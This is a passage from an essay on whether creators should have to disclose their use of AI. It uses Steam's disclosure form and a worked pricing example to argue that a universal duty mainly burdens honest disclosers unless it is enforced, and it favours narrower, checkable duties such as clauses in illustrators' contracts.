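The share nearly doubled in 2026 even though Valve had narrowed its form. Although these figures don't give a compliance rate, because they can't count developers who used AI and kept quiet, they show that thousands of people will publicly admit to using it when a shop asks them directly. Developers can't release a game without completing the survey, and Valve compares their answers with the game. Many also have little to lose, since most new releases attract hardly any players.

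Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many of its authors report their AI text, including those whose novels Chakrabarty and colleagues' software flagged.

### Would a universal duty help honest makers?

Requiring everyone to disclose AI use would make a missing label more informative, which helps people who work without AI, but it would also make lying more profitable. In the earlier example, people made 40% of a website's pictures without AI. Suppose buyers pay nothing extra for a picture labelled as AI-made, £100 extra for one they are certain a person made, and a proportionate amount when they are unsure. If nobody discloses, every picture earns an extra £40. If half of the AI users disclose, every unlabelled picture, including those made with AI, earns an extra £57. If 95% disclose, that rises to £93.

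Each disclosure benefits illustrators who draw by hand, but it also benefits the AI users who still conceal their use. If the website catches one cheat in ten, it has to fine them more than £570 per picture to make concealment unprofitable when half of AI users disclose, and more than £930 when 95% do. Honest AI users earn nothing extra in either case, and they give up more by disclosing as more of the others disclose.

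A duty to disclose therefore removes honest makers' disadvantage against those who conceal their AI use only if it is enforced. Enforcement may be possible for wholly generated books or videos, which software can often recognise. Nobody can detect that a chatbot suggested a plot, or that an illustrator copied a generated layout by hand. Automatic labels can also miss deliberate deception, where they are most needed. YouTube permanently labels videos made with its own AI tools and videos whose origin records show that AI generated them, but someone can avoid the label by using another tool and removing the record.

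Even if disclosure rules were perfectly enforced, people would trust honest AI users less than those who used none, because disclosure lowers trust even when it is compulsory. Compulsory disclosure might slowly help honest users by showing how common AI use is. Players who see a disclosure on two in five new games can no longer think AI use is unusual. Researchers could test whether this helps by measuring each year how much a disclosure reduces players' interest in otherwise similar games.

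For now, a duty to disclose every use of AI in every work would mostly burden the people who obey it. Narrower duties are easier to justify where a work serves as proof of skill, such as in competitions, job applications and commissions, and where somebody can check the disclosure. For example, a publisher could ask each illustrator which parts of the final pictures, if any, were made with AI, and write the answer into the contract. The illustrator would then know what to disclose, and a rival who lied would risk having to repay the fee.
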